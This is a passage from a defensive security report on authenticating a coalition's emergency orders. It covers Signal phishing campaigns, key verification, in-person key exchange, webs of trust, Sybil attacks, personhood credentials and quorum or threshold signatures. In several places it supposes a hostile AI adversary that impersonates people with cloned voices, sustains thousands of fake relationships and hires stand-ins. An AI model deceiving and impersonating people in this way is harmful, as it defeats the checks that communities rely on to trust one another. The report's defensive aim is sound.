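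The attackers used two main methods. One was to take over the whole account. A Signal account is tied to a phone number, and Signal texts a code to that number when somebody sets up the account on a new phone. The attacker starts this process with the victim's number, then poses as "Signal Support" and asks the victim for the code and the account PIN. In one of the fake messages in the FBI and CISA warning, the attacker asks for the code and then advises the victim not to tell it to anyone, "Not even Signal employees." A victim who sends the code and PIN loses access to the account.

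The other method exploits linked devices, a feature that lets people use one account on a phone and a computer. Users link a new device by scanning a QR code. The Record's *Russian state hackers spy on Ukrainian military through Signal app* reports that attackers disguise these codes as group invitations or security alerts. Once the victim scans one, the attacker's device also receives new messages. The victim keeps full access and may not notice unless they check the list of linked devices.

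Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, received one of the fake support messages and investigated it. He concluded that he was probably one of more than 13,500 targets (Apostol, *Russian Hackers Target 13,500 Signal Accounts in Hijacking Campaign*). He later counted more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database in January (Reuter, 2026, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*). The victims in Germany reportedly included two ministers and the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The success rate is unknown because Amnesty counted the targets of one operation, while the FBI counted victims worldwide.

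By June the attackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which open a user's stored messages. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that a stolen key still works if the victim loses the account and creates a new one with the same number. The attacker may therefore be able to take over the new account too. The victim has to generate a new recovery key, but the attacker will still have any old messages already copied. If the coordinator had ever sent code words through the app, the coalition would have to replace them all.

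### From one stolen account to the next

A stolen account gives the attacker a contact list, old conversations to imitate and a sender whom other people trust. Attackers took over the account of Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard and Hock, 2026) reports that some of his contacts then received a false invitation to a WhatsApp channel in his name, another phishing attempt. The phishing software behind it had sold for $690 on Russian hacker forums. The journalists traced the operation to Russian servers and tools but found no direct evidence that the Russian state was involved.

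A new wave of phishing reached France by mid-October 2026 and Germany in November. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, describes messages sent in a German journalist's name to about half a dozen others. They contained a link that seemed to lead to a video conference but was meant to make the recipients add the attacker's device to their Telegram accounts. A French lawyer, Guillaume Champeau, got a message that appeared to come from a good friend, inviting him to a group for collecting information about events affecting critical infrastructure. A coalition might send the same kind of invitation. The member of parliament Éric Bothorel received his invitation through an acquaintance's compromised account, according to UNN's *Hackers linked to the FSB are targeting European journalists and politicians* (2026).

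Fakti.bg's *Hristo Grozev reports phishing attack linked to the FSB* recounts that one recipient, the investigative journalist Christo Grozev, noticed that the English seemed to be translated from Russian. A language model wouldn't leave that clue, and it could also read years of a victim's messages and continue conversations with thousands of contacts at once, each in the right tone.

If an adversary uses one stolen account to send such an invitation to the other 299 members, and 1% accept, the adversary gains about three more accounts. It can then send the next invitation from several colleagues' accounts, so that the colleagues seem to agree with one another. Signal has announced extra warnings for first messages from unknown numbers, but these won't help if the message comes from a colleague's account.

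Asking "Is that really you?" in the same chat is useless, because whoever holds the account will answer. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) suggests looking for people who appear twice in a group's member list, since a victim who creates a new account will be listed alongside the stolen one. It advises members to check by email or phone and have the administrator remove both accounts. The real person can then ask to rejoin. Attackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" to avoid notice. If the administrator may be compromised, members should leave and start a new group. A coalition would have to plan this move in advance, because an adversary who had read the old group's messages could easily send a convincing invitation to a fake one.

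### What encryption and signatures prove

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the company that carries it can't read it. Signal's version has been checked unusually thoroughly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that its core code meets its main security guarantees. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the agents wrote over three million lines of proof, which a computer checked down to the level of machine instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, notes that the same tool correctly found known flaws in older versions. The proof covers one-to-one chats but not group chats, the phone apps or the way phones generate keys, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's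 encryption code* (2026).

Even a perfect proof that the code was correct would not have helped Freytag von Loringhoven's contacts, because the attackers had taken over his account. Encryption protects a conversation with whoever controls the key at the other end. A digital signature has the same limit, since it proves only that somebody used the coordinator's private key.

For orders, signatures still have an important advantage over chat encryption, because a site that receives a forwarded order can check the signature itself. In a one-to-one chat, Signal authenticates each message with a secret key that both phones hold, so either phone could have produced it. If site 7 forwards an order from such a chat to site 8, site 8 has to trust site 7 that the order is genuine.

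To prevent replays, the coordinator should sign a complete text, such as "Order 118: disconnect site 7 at 06:00 on 9 March. Void after 06:30." All eleven other sites can check the signature in a second, compared with 33 minutes of call-backs. For the most dangerous orders they can do both, with the call going to a phone that has nothing to do with the signing device. (Weaknesses in the mathematics of signatures are a separate risk, which a second signature scheme reduces.)

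### Checking whose key it is

Messaging apps normally get a contact's public key from the company's server. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, describes how a compromised server could give the shift leader's phone a false key in place of the coordinator's. The phone would then encrypt messages meant for the coordinator with the attacker's key. If the server also gives the coordinator's phone a false key for the shift leader, the attacker can read each message, change it, and encrypt it again for the intended recipient, while both phones show a normal encrypted chat.

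Signal's safety numbers are meant to expose an attacker who has substituted encryption keys. Each phone calculates a 60-digit number from the two public keys it is using for a conversation. The numbers match if both phones have the real keys and differ otherwise. The two people can compare them by reading the digits to each other or by scanning a QR code when they meet.

Few people compare keys correctly without help. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder and colleagues reported that 21 of 28 participants failed to do so. Vaziripour and colleagues, in *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), tested 36 pairs of people on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. After hearing only about the threats, 14% of the pairs found and completed the comparison. This rose to 79% when the researchers also explained why the comparison matters. That is encouraging for a coalition, which can train its members,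 though about a fifth of the pairs still failed. Participants in both studies were completing a task for researchers. In everyday use, "hardly anyone" compared safety numbers, according to Adam Boynton of the software company Jamf, quoted in TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks*.

Key transparency transfers most of this work to software. WhatsApp introduced it in 2023 and Messenger in November 2025, as Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced. Signal followed in August 2026, and Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes a combination of checks by the user, the user's contacts and outside auditors. In outline, such a system works like this:

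1. The company keeps a log of which public key belongs to each account, and publishes a short hash that changes if anyone alters any entry.
2. Auditors check that each new version of the log adds to the old one without rewriting it. Signal has three auditors.
3. The shift leader's phone checks that the coordinator's key is in the log.
4. The coordinator's phone checks that the log lists the right key for the coordinator.

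If a server gives the shift leader a false key, it must either put that key in the log, where the coordinator's phone will find it, or show the two phones different logs, which the auditors make much harder to hide.

The automatic check requires the contact's phone number, so it doesn't work for members who know each other only by username. It may also stop working when a contact changes their number. In that case, Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* recommends comparing safety numbers, ideally in person. Meta (2023) likewise describes key transparency as a complement to scanning QR codes.

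A larger gap in both methods is that they check keys, not who is using them. Signal gives a linked device the same identity key as the phone, so the safety number doesn't change when a victim scans a malicious QR code, and the log remains correct. When an attacker takes over a whole account, the new phone gets a new key and contacts see a notice, but they see the same notice when a member replaces a phone. If the 300 members each replace or reset their phone every three years, that makes about 100 innocent notices a year, and members would soon stop reading them. A coalition can avoid this by asking members to announce a new phone in advance through their duty desk, and treating any unannounced change as a hijacking until someone has checked.

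### Short codes read aloud

Some systems for encrypted phone calls use a much shorter code. The two phones agree on a key, and each calculates a code from it, perhaps two words, which the speakers read to each other. An interceptor has to agree on a separate key with each phone, so the phones will almost certainly show different codes. Before the phones exchange the values that determine the key, one commits to its value by sending a hash of it, which prevents the interceptor from trying thousands of keys until the codes match. With a 16-bit code, the interceptor gets one attempt, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of a match.

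This check can fail because the speakers read the codes over the same line they are checking. Suppose the coordinator's phone shows "harbour violin" and the shift leader's shows "pencil glacier". The coordinator says "harbour violin", and the interceptor's software replaces it with "pencil glacier" in the coordinator's voice. It does the same in the other direction, so both people think the codes match.

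Shirvanian and Saxena built this attack in 2014 and described it in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*. One version rearranged code words the victim had spoken on earlier calls, and the other generated new ones from less than three minutes of the victim's recorded speech. They tested the attack with 30 listeners and with software, and concluded that both versions worked against codes made of numbers, words or whole sentences. Voice cloning has improved greatly since then, and a two-word code gives a listener almost no speech to judge. The short code is still useful if the speakers compare it in person or through another channel, such as a landline. Meeting in person is also the best time to exchange keys.

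### Signing what the owner never saw

All of these methods assume that the phone or computer has not been compromised. On an infected laptop, the coordinator types "disconnect site 4" and sees those words on the screen, while the malware sends "disconnect site 7" to the signing program. The signature is valid, and the key never leaves the laptop. Thieves used this kind of deception to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

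A coordinator whose device is hacked may not have done anything careless. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* confirmed in October 2026 that commercial spyware had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera through targeted advertisements, without anyone clicking on them. The lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that somebody had used Pegasus spyware to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. Spyware customers mostly want to read and listen, but spyware with that much control over a phone could also change what the phone displays or signs.

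AI makes such attacks easier to prepare. In 2026, AI systems found serious flaws in widely used software that human experts had missed for years, and an adversary can use a new flaw against each device until its owner installs a fix. A coalition should therefore sign its orders on a device that runs as little software as possible.

A hardware key is a small device that stores a private key and signs with it internally, so an adversary can't copy the private key. Many have a button but no screen. The coordinator must press the button to sign, which stops an adversary from using the key while the coordinator is asleep, but the coordinator can't see what they are approving. A hardware key with its own display shows the text it is about to sign. If the coordinator typed "site 4" and the display shows "DISCONNECT SITE 7", the coordinator can refuse. The display must show the actual order, because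 nobody can tell from a string of random-looking digits whether a computer has changed the order.

The main benefit of such a device is that it runs far less code than a phone. If there is one exploitable flaw for every 100,000 lines of code, a phone with 20 million lines would have about 200 flaws, while a hardware key with 50,000 lines would have about a 60% chance of having none. The DeepMind proof suggests that defenders could also use AI to prove that programs of this size work correctly. But an adversary can buy the same device and have AI study it for weeks, and any flaw it found would affect every member who uses that type of device. It would be prudent to issue devices from two manufacturers and require a signature from each for the most dangerous orders.

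A computer that has never been connected to a network is harder to reach. The coordinator types the order into it, and it displays the signed order as a QR code, which can be photographed and sent with an ordinary phone. Nothing from the phone enters the signing computer. The computer may have many known flaws because it never gets updates, but the adversary can't exploit them without a way in, which is usually a USB stick. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, used infected sticks to reach isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site. Someone could also have tampered with the computer before the coalition bought it, so it is safer to buy one off the shelf in a randomly chosen shop than to order one under the coalition's name.

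The receiving end needs the same care, because an infected computer at site 7 can show "signature valid" beside any text. Site 7 can keep a cheap tablet that has never been online, load it with the public keys of the few people who may issue orders, and scan the QR code with its camera. Unlike the signing computer, the tablet has to process data that the adversary may have written, so the software that reads the code should be very simple. The shift leader should act on the text that the tablet displays, not on the version in the email.

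Paper has no software to attack, so the shift leader can use it to check an order that arrives on an infected phone. With the authentication code described earlier, they look up the order's number on a printed list, work out the tag from the secret sheet with a pocket calculator, and compare it with the tag that arrived. If the phone changed the order, the tags will almost certainly differ. The check takes a few minutes, and an arithmetic mistake would make site 7 reject a genuine order, so two people should work out the tag separately. The secret sheet also has to be made without an infected machine. A modern office printer is a networked computer that may store what it prints, so members should write the secret numbers out by hand and leave their phones outside the room.

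## Verifying members in person, and how far it scales

Someone has to get every key and secret sheet to the right person, and the safest way is to hand it over in person. When the coordinator and the shift leader from site 7 sit at one table, there is no network between them, so the adversary can't change their words or substitute a cloned face. (An impostor could still wear an earpiece and have an AI system supply the answers.)

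A meeting proves that a living person is present and holds a particular key, but not that the name on their passport is real, that their phone is free of spyware, or that they support the coalition. Forgers sell fake passports, and an AI system with money can hire somebody to attend.

People are also bad at checking identity documents. Members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, certify each other's keys at "key-signing parties", where they used to stand in two long lines and inspect one another's documents. At the 2006 party, a well-known member showed an official-looking card from the "Transnational Republic", which isn't a country, and many people accepted it. With so many participants, everyone could assume that somebody else had checked properly. Debian then switched to fewer, longer conversations.

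### What happens at the meeting

The two people first establish who they are. This is easy if they have worked together for years. Otherwise, somebody who knows both should introduce them. In *kernel.org status*, a 2011 discussion among Linux developers, one developer pointed out that any American high school student knows how easy it is to get fake ID, and suggested relying on personal knowledge of how someone talks instead. Two strangers in a coalition can meet at the workplace of one of them, where a forged passport is much less useful because colleagues know the real employee.

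They then exchange keys. The coordinator's signing device shows its public key as a QR code, and the shift leader's offline tablet scans it. Then the tablet shows its key and the signing device scans it. If they also want a secret sheet for the most dangerous orders, they write out two copies by hand.

Next, the two members check that they hold the same key or secret sheet. For a key, each device shows a fingerprint, which is a short hash of the key, and they compare the two screens. For a secret sheet, they can lay their copies side by side. Each then works out the tag for a practice order, and they cross out the line they used. For larger groups, Debian uses a single printed list of everyone's keys. Participants confirm that all copies have the same hash and that their own entry is correct. They then only need to check each other's identities.

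Before they part, they agree on what to do if either loses a key, including whom to visit and when the key will expire anyway.

### Pairs, hubs, cells and webs

If every pair of members needs its own shared secret, n members need n(n − 1)/2 exchanges. Each of the n members must meet n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each meeting twice.

| Members | Meetings if every pair meets | Meetings with a single hub |
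|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 |

Introductions reduce the number of in-person checks a coalition needs. Once the coordinator has verified a shift leader's public key in person, the coordinator can sign a statement that the key belongs to that shift leader. Anyone who has the coordinator's real public key can check the statement and then check the shift leader's signatures without having met that person.

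With a single hub, the coordinator meets every member and makes all the introductions. An adversary that steals the coordinator's key can introduce anyone. In a tree of cells, each site has a leader who verifies the local members, and the coordinator verifies the leaders. In a web, any member can introduce any other, and members follow chains of introductions to reach people they don't know.

Longer chains of in-person checks are less reliable. If each check has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a chain of five has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, chance of containing at least one error.

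Suppose that each exchange in the coalition of 300 takes ten minutes and that any two of its 12 sites are four hours apart. If every pair had to meet, the members could gather in one hall and hold 299 rounds of 150 simultaneous meetings. This would take about 50 hours, or more than six working days, and nobody would be left at the sites during that time.

A coordinator acting as the hub would also spend 50 hours on exchanges, plus 48 hours travelling to the other eleven sites and home again. The total is about two and a half working weeks.

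A tree also takes 299 meetings, but 288 of them are between colleagues at the same site. Each leader can verify 24 people in four hours, and eleven leaders then travel to site 1, so the process takes about two days. While there, all 12 leaders can verify one another in under two hours. Doing so shortens the chain between ordinary members at different sites from four checks to three and lets the sites still authenticate each other if the coordinator disappears.

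A web where each member verifies ten others requires 1,500 exchanges in total and takes each person 100 minutes. If the links were spread at random, a chain of three checks would connect most pairs of members. But people mostly know colleagues at their own site, so somebody has to plan the links between sites.

| Design for 300 members | Meetings | Total travel | Checks between members at different sites | Chance of error | If an adversary steals one key |
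|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 44,850 | 2,200 hours | 1 | 2% | It can pose as that member |
| Hub | 299 | 48 hours | 2 | 4% | The hub's key lets it introduce anyone |
| Tree of cells | 299 | 88 hours | 4 | 8% | A leader's key lets it introduce people at that site |
| Web, ten links each | 1,500 | Depends on the links | About 3 | 6% | Any member's key lets it introduce newcomers |

A tree with extra links between the leaders seems best at this size. For important contacts, members can require two separate chains to agree. If each chain has a 6% chance of error and the errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.35% of the time.

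The 2% describes honest mistakes, but in a web of trust an impostor can look for the most careless member. If an impostor approaches 100 members and each has a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for them, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A coalition could therefore let everyone help verify existing members but allow only the site leaders to admit new ones.

Using several hubs instead of one would remove the dependence on a single person. A kernel.org page, *The following keys are listed for linusw*, lists six "trust anchors" for developers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and a developer needs a direct signature from only one of them. But an adversary can then target any of the six keys. If each has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen is nearly 6%.

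### How PGP's web of trust fared

The largest web of introductions grew around PGP, an encryption program released in 1991. Users signed each other's keys, often at key-signing parties, and published the signatures on public keyservers. The relevant measure is the size of the "strong set", the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. It contained 2,047 keys in January 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

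Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) found in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* that by December 2009 the strong set, the largest group of keys that could all reach one another through chains of signatures, had grown to about 45,000 keys. That was under 2% of the 2.7 million keys on the servers. The rest had no signatures or belonged to small, separate groups. Even within the strong set, the average chain had six links, while GnuPG, the usual free version of the software, accepted at most five by default. Three quarters of the keys in the set could reach no more than 30,500 others within that limit.

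The web of trust was at least robust, unlike a hub design. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys from their data, about 40,000 remained connected.

Growth then slowed. Pennock (2013), in *Size of the PGP userbase?*, put the strong set at about 53,000 keys in December 2013. Organising the meetings was probably part of the problem, because even a dedicated event creates few links. In the weeks after the signing party at Debian's 2009 conference, the average participant's key was directly linked to only about 12% of the others. Software has made the exchange faster. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, describes a 2026 event where 200 people used a phone app to make 650 connections in a day. That is still only 3% of the possible pairs, and a quick exchange of contacts between strangers verifies very little.

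The keyservers were the weakest part of the system, because they let anybody attach a signature to anybody's key and never deleted one. In 2019 an attacker used this to make two well-known developers' keys unusable. Decipher's *openpgp certificate attack worries experts* reports that one key had nearly 150,000 signatures, and that GnuPG essentially stopped working when it tried to import such a key. One of the victims, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, notes in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that an earlier attack had used only about 5,000 signatures. The blog post *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) recommended that people stop using keyservers. GnuPG soon began ignoring other people's signatures from keyservers by default, which left ordinary users with little of the public web of trust.

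Smaller webs of trust survived where somebody maintained them. corbet (2019) reported in *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust* that the kernel developers had taken over managing their own. According to the project's current instructions, *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key needs a signature from somebody already in the collection, so that every chain of signatures leads back to the head maintainer, Linus Torvalds. Maintainers add the updates by hand. This design is close to a tree, and it serves a group roughly the size of a coalition, whose members already meet at conferences.

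Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, call the kernel's system "neither scalable nor private" and propose a replacement, which they are helping to build. Their objection about scale matters less for 300 people than for the tens of thousands of other open-source projects. Privacy is a more serious problem for a coalition, because a published web of signatures shows the adversary who has met whom.

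### Keys delivered by courier

Governments have long sent couriers to deliver secret keys. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, encrypted messages with tapes of random characters that each side used only once. Each country made tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Delivering keys by hand works well for two parties that exchange few messages.

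Couriers can't protect a key after they hand it over. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The lists had reached the Navy safely, and Walker copied them while they were in his care. US rules for top-secret keys require two people to handle them together, and a coalition could require the same for the secret sheets at each site.

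### One actor enrolling many members

An adversary can also join the coalition under many names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed this problem in computer networks. Many networks store data with several participants or ask several of them the same question, so that one dishonest participant does little harm. This protection fails if one actor secretly runs most of the participants. Similarly, an adversary that enrolled 301 false members in a coalition with 300 real ones would have a majority.

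Douceur considered how a group might detect this without a central authority. The group could give every applicant a puzzle that takes an hour of computing, but an adversary with a thousand times the computing power of an ordinary member could solve a thousand in that hour. If applicants took the test at different times, a single computer could pass as any number of them. The group could instead accept anyone whom three existing members vouch for, but once three false members are in, they can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

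Even a few false members can compromise a group if they are patient. In the XZ attack, discovered in 2024, attackers working under a developer's name that was probably invented spent about two years making useful contributions to a widely used Linux utility, gained control of it and inserted a back door. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, had pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help.

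Ulrich and colleagues considered such attacks on PGP unlikely, because users decide personally which introducers to trust and wouldn't choose strangers. That was reasonable in 2011, when a person had to put time into each fake friendship. An AI system could keep up a thousand of them at once, so a coalition should insist on meeting applicants in person before admitting them.

### Counting bodies

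*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes pseudonym parties, which limit each person to one identity without asking for names. People gather in an enclosed place, and each gets exactly one anonymous digital token on the way out. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone who was there can compare its length with the size of the crowd. The tokens expire at the next party. Several towns can hold parties at the same time so that nobody can attend two. A coalition with 12 sites could count its members at all of them at noon on the same day.

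An adversary can still hire fifty people to attend in person, but it has to find, pay and trust each of them, whereas creating another false identity online takes almost no extra money or effort.

Personhood credentials aim for a similar result without regular gatherings. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose in *Personhood credentials* that a government or another trusted organisation should give each person at most one credential, kept on their phone. The phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing anything about whose it is. Websites also can't link a person's visits to different services.

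The proposal depends on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or to break the best cryptography. The second of these looks a little less certain after the cryptanalysis of 2026. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people could sell or lend their credentials, and that issuers would gain power over who can take part in online life. If several organisations issue credentials, one person may be able to get one from each.

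World ID, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses biometrics to stop people from enrolling more than once. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system checks that they haven't been enrolled before and sends a credential to the person's phone. By April 2026, 18 million people had enrolled, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Authorities in countries including Spain, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea had banned the project or taken action against it.

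The company behind the Orb has since turned to business customers. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company launched tools for banks and AI agents in October. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company announced layoffs and planned to shrink its presence in most countries. The same article gives 450 million users, which can't be the number of people scanned if the earlier figure is right.

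Matt Moynahan, whose company GetReal Security sells rival protection against deepfakes, objects that World ID relies on a single biometric and verifies a person at one moment. The company behind World ID replies that its new version can confirm that the same person is still present, replace compromised keys and restore lost accounts. A coalition using World ID would also depend on a company with close links to an AI developer, which would be a problem if the hostile AI came from that developer.

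The main limitation of a personhood credential for a coalition is that it doesn't prove membership. It would keep an adversary's software from enrolling a thousand times, but billions of people with no connection to the coalition could qualify for one. Proof of identity isn't enough either. The kernel developer tglx (2011) wrote that a PGP signature from Torvalds would establish who somebody was but was no "free ticket" to an account on the project's servers. LF Decentralized Trust accordingly treats membership credentials as a separate kind, which a community issues to its own members, so a coalition would still have to decide whom to admit.

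### Replacing a lost or captured key

Suppose site 7 gets this message: "This is the coordinator. My key was stolen. Here is my new one." Site 7 can't authenticate the message with the old key, because a thief could have signed it, or with the new key, because site 7 has never seen it before. The message may come from the coordinator or from an impostor trying to get site 7 to accept a false key.

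The coalition can treat the two halves of the message differently. It should suspend a key on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken suspension delays a member by a few hours, while a thief with a working key could cause the loss of a data centre. It should accept a new key only after a meeting. Attackers can abuse false theft reports as easily as forged duress signals, so a local colleague should immediately ask the member in person and reinstate the key if the report was false.

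Members can also prepare a revocation certificate, a signed statement that cancels a key. After an intruder broke into the kernel project's servers in 2011, Anvin (2011) told developers in *kernel.org status* to make new keys and to create and save a revocation certificate for each. Anyone who finds the certificate can use it to cancel the key but not to sign orders, so a member can safely leave a printed copy with a colleague at another site.

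A coordinator can replace some lost keys without meeting people in person again. The kernel project's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that a PGP key is usually a collection of subkeys for different purposes, one of which certifies the others. If the coordinator keeps the certifying key offline in a safe and loses only the laptop with the signing subkey, the coordinator can cancel that subkey and certify a new one, and Site 7 can check both changes remotely. If somebody has also opened the safe, the coordinator has to see people in person again.

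An ordinary member who needs a new key goes to their site leader, who knows them by sight. With about 100 devices replaced a year across the coalition, each leader handles about eight, which takes less than two hours in total. A site leader who needs a new key has to travel to another leader, and the coordinator should visit at least two.

News of a cancelled key also has to reach everybody, and an adversary that controls the network can hold it back. The coordinator can counter this by signing a numbered list of valid keys every day. A site that hasn't received the day's list knows that its information is out of date, and can refuse dangerous orders until it has telephoned another site or sent somebody there. However, an adversary can then block the list to stop genuine orders. Expiry dates on keys limit the damage if nobody notices that a key has been stolen.

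Large key replacements take longer than organisers expect. In 2009 Debian still had 125 keys in an obsolete format, and *Breaking the Web of Trust* (2009) reports that many of their owners already had a newer key but hadn't answered emails about removing the old one. When the project removed its short 1,024-bit keys in January 2015, after six months' notice, 252 developers, about a quarter of the total, lost full access. Two and a half years later, 167 of them had no replacement. Many had probably already become inactive. A coalition would want to know which members are inactive before an emergency happens, so it makes sense to have every member's key expire once a year unless the site leader has seen them.

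Losing the coordinator who acts as the hub is the hardest case. Maruccia's *Linux gets a continuity plan for the day Linus Torvalds steps aside* describes the Linux kernel project's plan for when Torvalds can't continue. Within 72 hours, an organiser has to start a discussion with the people who attended the last maintainers' summit, and they announce a successor within two weeks. Relying on people who met recently is a good idea for a coalition too, because they can recognise each other. But two weeks is far too slow during an attack, so the site leaders should choose a deputy beforehand and verify the deputy's key at the same meeting as the coordinator's. If an adversary has used the coordinator's stolen key to introduce false members, each site can go back to a paper copy of the key list dated before the theft.

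### What a meeting reveals

An adversary can also learn from meetings who belongs to the coalition. If eleven site leaders travel to site 1 on the same Tuesday, airline bookings, number-plate cameras and phone locations will show it. If each leader is normally in that city one day in twenty, the chance of all eleven being there on a given day by coincidence is 0.05¹¹, or about one in 200 trillion. Switching off their phones may make the pattern clearer, because eleven phones then go silent at once.

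Leaders can hide the exchange in travel that would happen anyway, such as a trade conference or a routine inspection, and leave their phones switched on at home or in the office. They can also spread the visits over several weeks, though this means starting later. Another advantage of the tree is that verifying members within a site attracts little attention, since colleagues see each other every day. The meeting of leaders is the most exposed part, because it puts everyone who can admit new members in one building. Splitting it into two groups that meet on different days, with one or two people attending both, is safer.

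## Requiring several people to confirm an order

If sites act on the coordinator's signature alone, anyone who steals the coordinator's key can shut down any of them. The coalition can instead name five confirmers, who take part in its decisions and therefore know whether an order is genuine. Sites then act only when a required number of confirmers, called the quorum, confirm the order. In general, sites act only when k of n named people confirm.

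### How large a quorum to require

Suppose the adversary has a 10% chance of faking any one confirmer's approval of a spoofed order, whether by stealing a key, learning a code or cloning a voice. When an order is genuine, site 7 has an 80% chance of reaching each confirmer in time. If all these chances are independent, the adversary fakes exactly three approvals with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%

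because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. Adding the chances of faking four or five gives 0.86%. The same calculation for each possible quorum gives:

| Quorum | Spoofed order passes | Genuine order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring all five confirmers to approve stops nearly every fake, but it also stops two thirds of genuine orders, which may suit the adversary just as well. When k of n confirmers must approve, the adversary has to fake k approvals to get a spoofed order through, or silence n − k + 1 confirmers to block a genuine one. With three of five, it needs three people either way. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with five confirmers the coalition can make one attack harder only by making the other easier. Adding confirmers helps against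 both. A quorum of five out of nine lets through 0.09% of spoofed orders and 98% of genuine ones.

These figures are for a single attempt. If the adversary could make 100 independent attempts against a quorum of three, it would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. So when a confirmer denies giving an approval, the coalition should treat this as a break-in and replace that person's codes and keys before the next order.

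### Two people at the cabinet

Site 7 can also require more than one person to carry out an order. Under the two-person rule, nobody can perform a dangerous action alone. In American missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Site 7 could put two locks on the cabinet that controls its links and give the keys to different people.

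In the earlier example, a spoofed order had a 22% chance of fooling at least one of the 25 people at site 7, but only a 2.6% chance of fooling two or more. Having two of them confirm each order adds only a short delay because they work in the same building. Requiring two remote confirmers, each with an 80% chance of being available, would block 36% of genuine orders. However, two colleagues in one control room often read the same screen, and the first can easily talk the second into agreeing.

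### Splitting a key among the confirmers

If site 7 simply counts signatures, a shift leader under pressure can decide to accept two instead of three. A threshold signature prevents this because each confirmer holds a share of one private key, and it takes at least three shares to produce a valid signature.

The usual way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 20, and all calculations are mod 101. To make three shares necessary, the coalition picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and uses this formula:

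f(x) = 20 + 7x + 3x² mod 101

The five confirmers receive f(1) to f(5), which are 30, 46, 68, 96 and 29. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three confirmers can work out f(0), which is the key. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 30 − 3 × 46 + 68 = 20. Two shares reveal nothing about the key, because for each of the 101 possible keys, exactly one curve fits both shares.

If the confirmers put their shares together on one computer, though, malware on that computer could copy the whole key. With a threshold signature, the confirmers combine partial signatures instead of shares. Suppose the signature on an order is the key multiplied by h, a number calculated from the order's text. The first three confirmers separately calculate 30h, 46h and 68h. Anyone can combine these as 3 × 30h − 3 × 46h + 68h = 20h, which is the signature the complete key would have produced. With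 ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 20h by h to find the key. Real schemes do the multiplication on an elliptic curve, where no published method can reverse it for curves of the size people use.

After a theft, the confirmers can create new shares of the same key. Old shares don't work with new ones, and the public key stays the same, so the sites don't have to change anything. But the finished signature doesn't show who took part, which makes it harder to find out whose share the adversary used. Elliptic curves are also among the older methods that AI cryptanalysis has put in some doubt. A coalition with an offline tablet at each site may do better to program the tablets to require three ordinary signatures from newer schemes. Threshold signatures are more useful for equipment that can check only one signature.

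### When one failure produces several approvals

The table assumes that the adversary has to defeat each confirmer separately. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common-cause compromise that lets it fake all five approvals at once, perhaps through a flaw in an app they all use. The chance that a spoofed order passes with a quorum of three is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 = 2.8%

More than two thirds of the risk now comes from the shared flaw. A quorum of five out of nine reduces the total only to 2.1%, and adding more confirmers cannot bring it below 2%. Giving two confirmers a different app would do more, because the flaw would then yield only three approvals, too few to meet a quorum of four.

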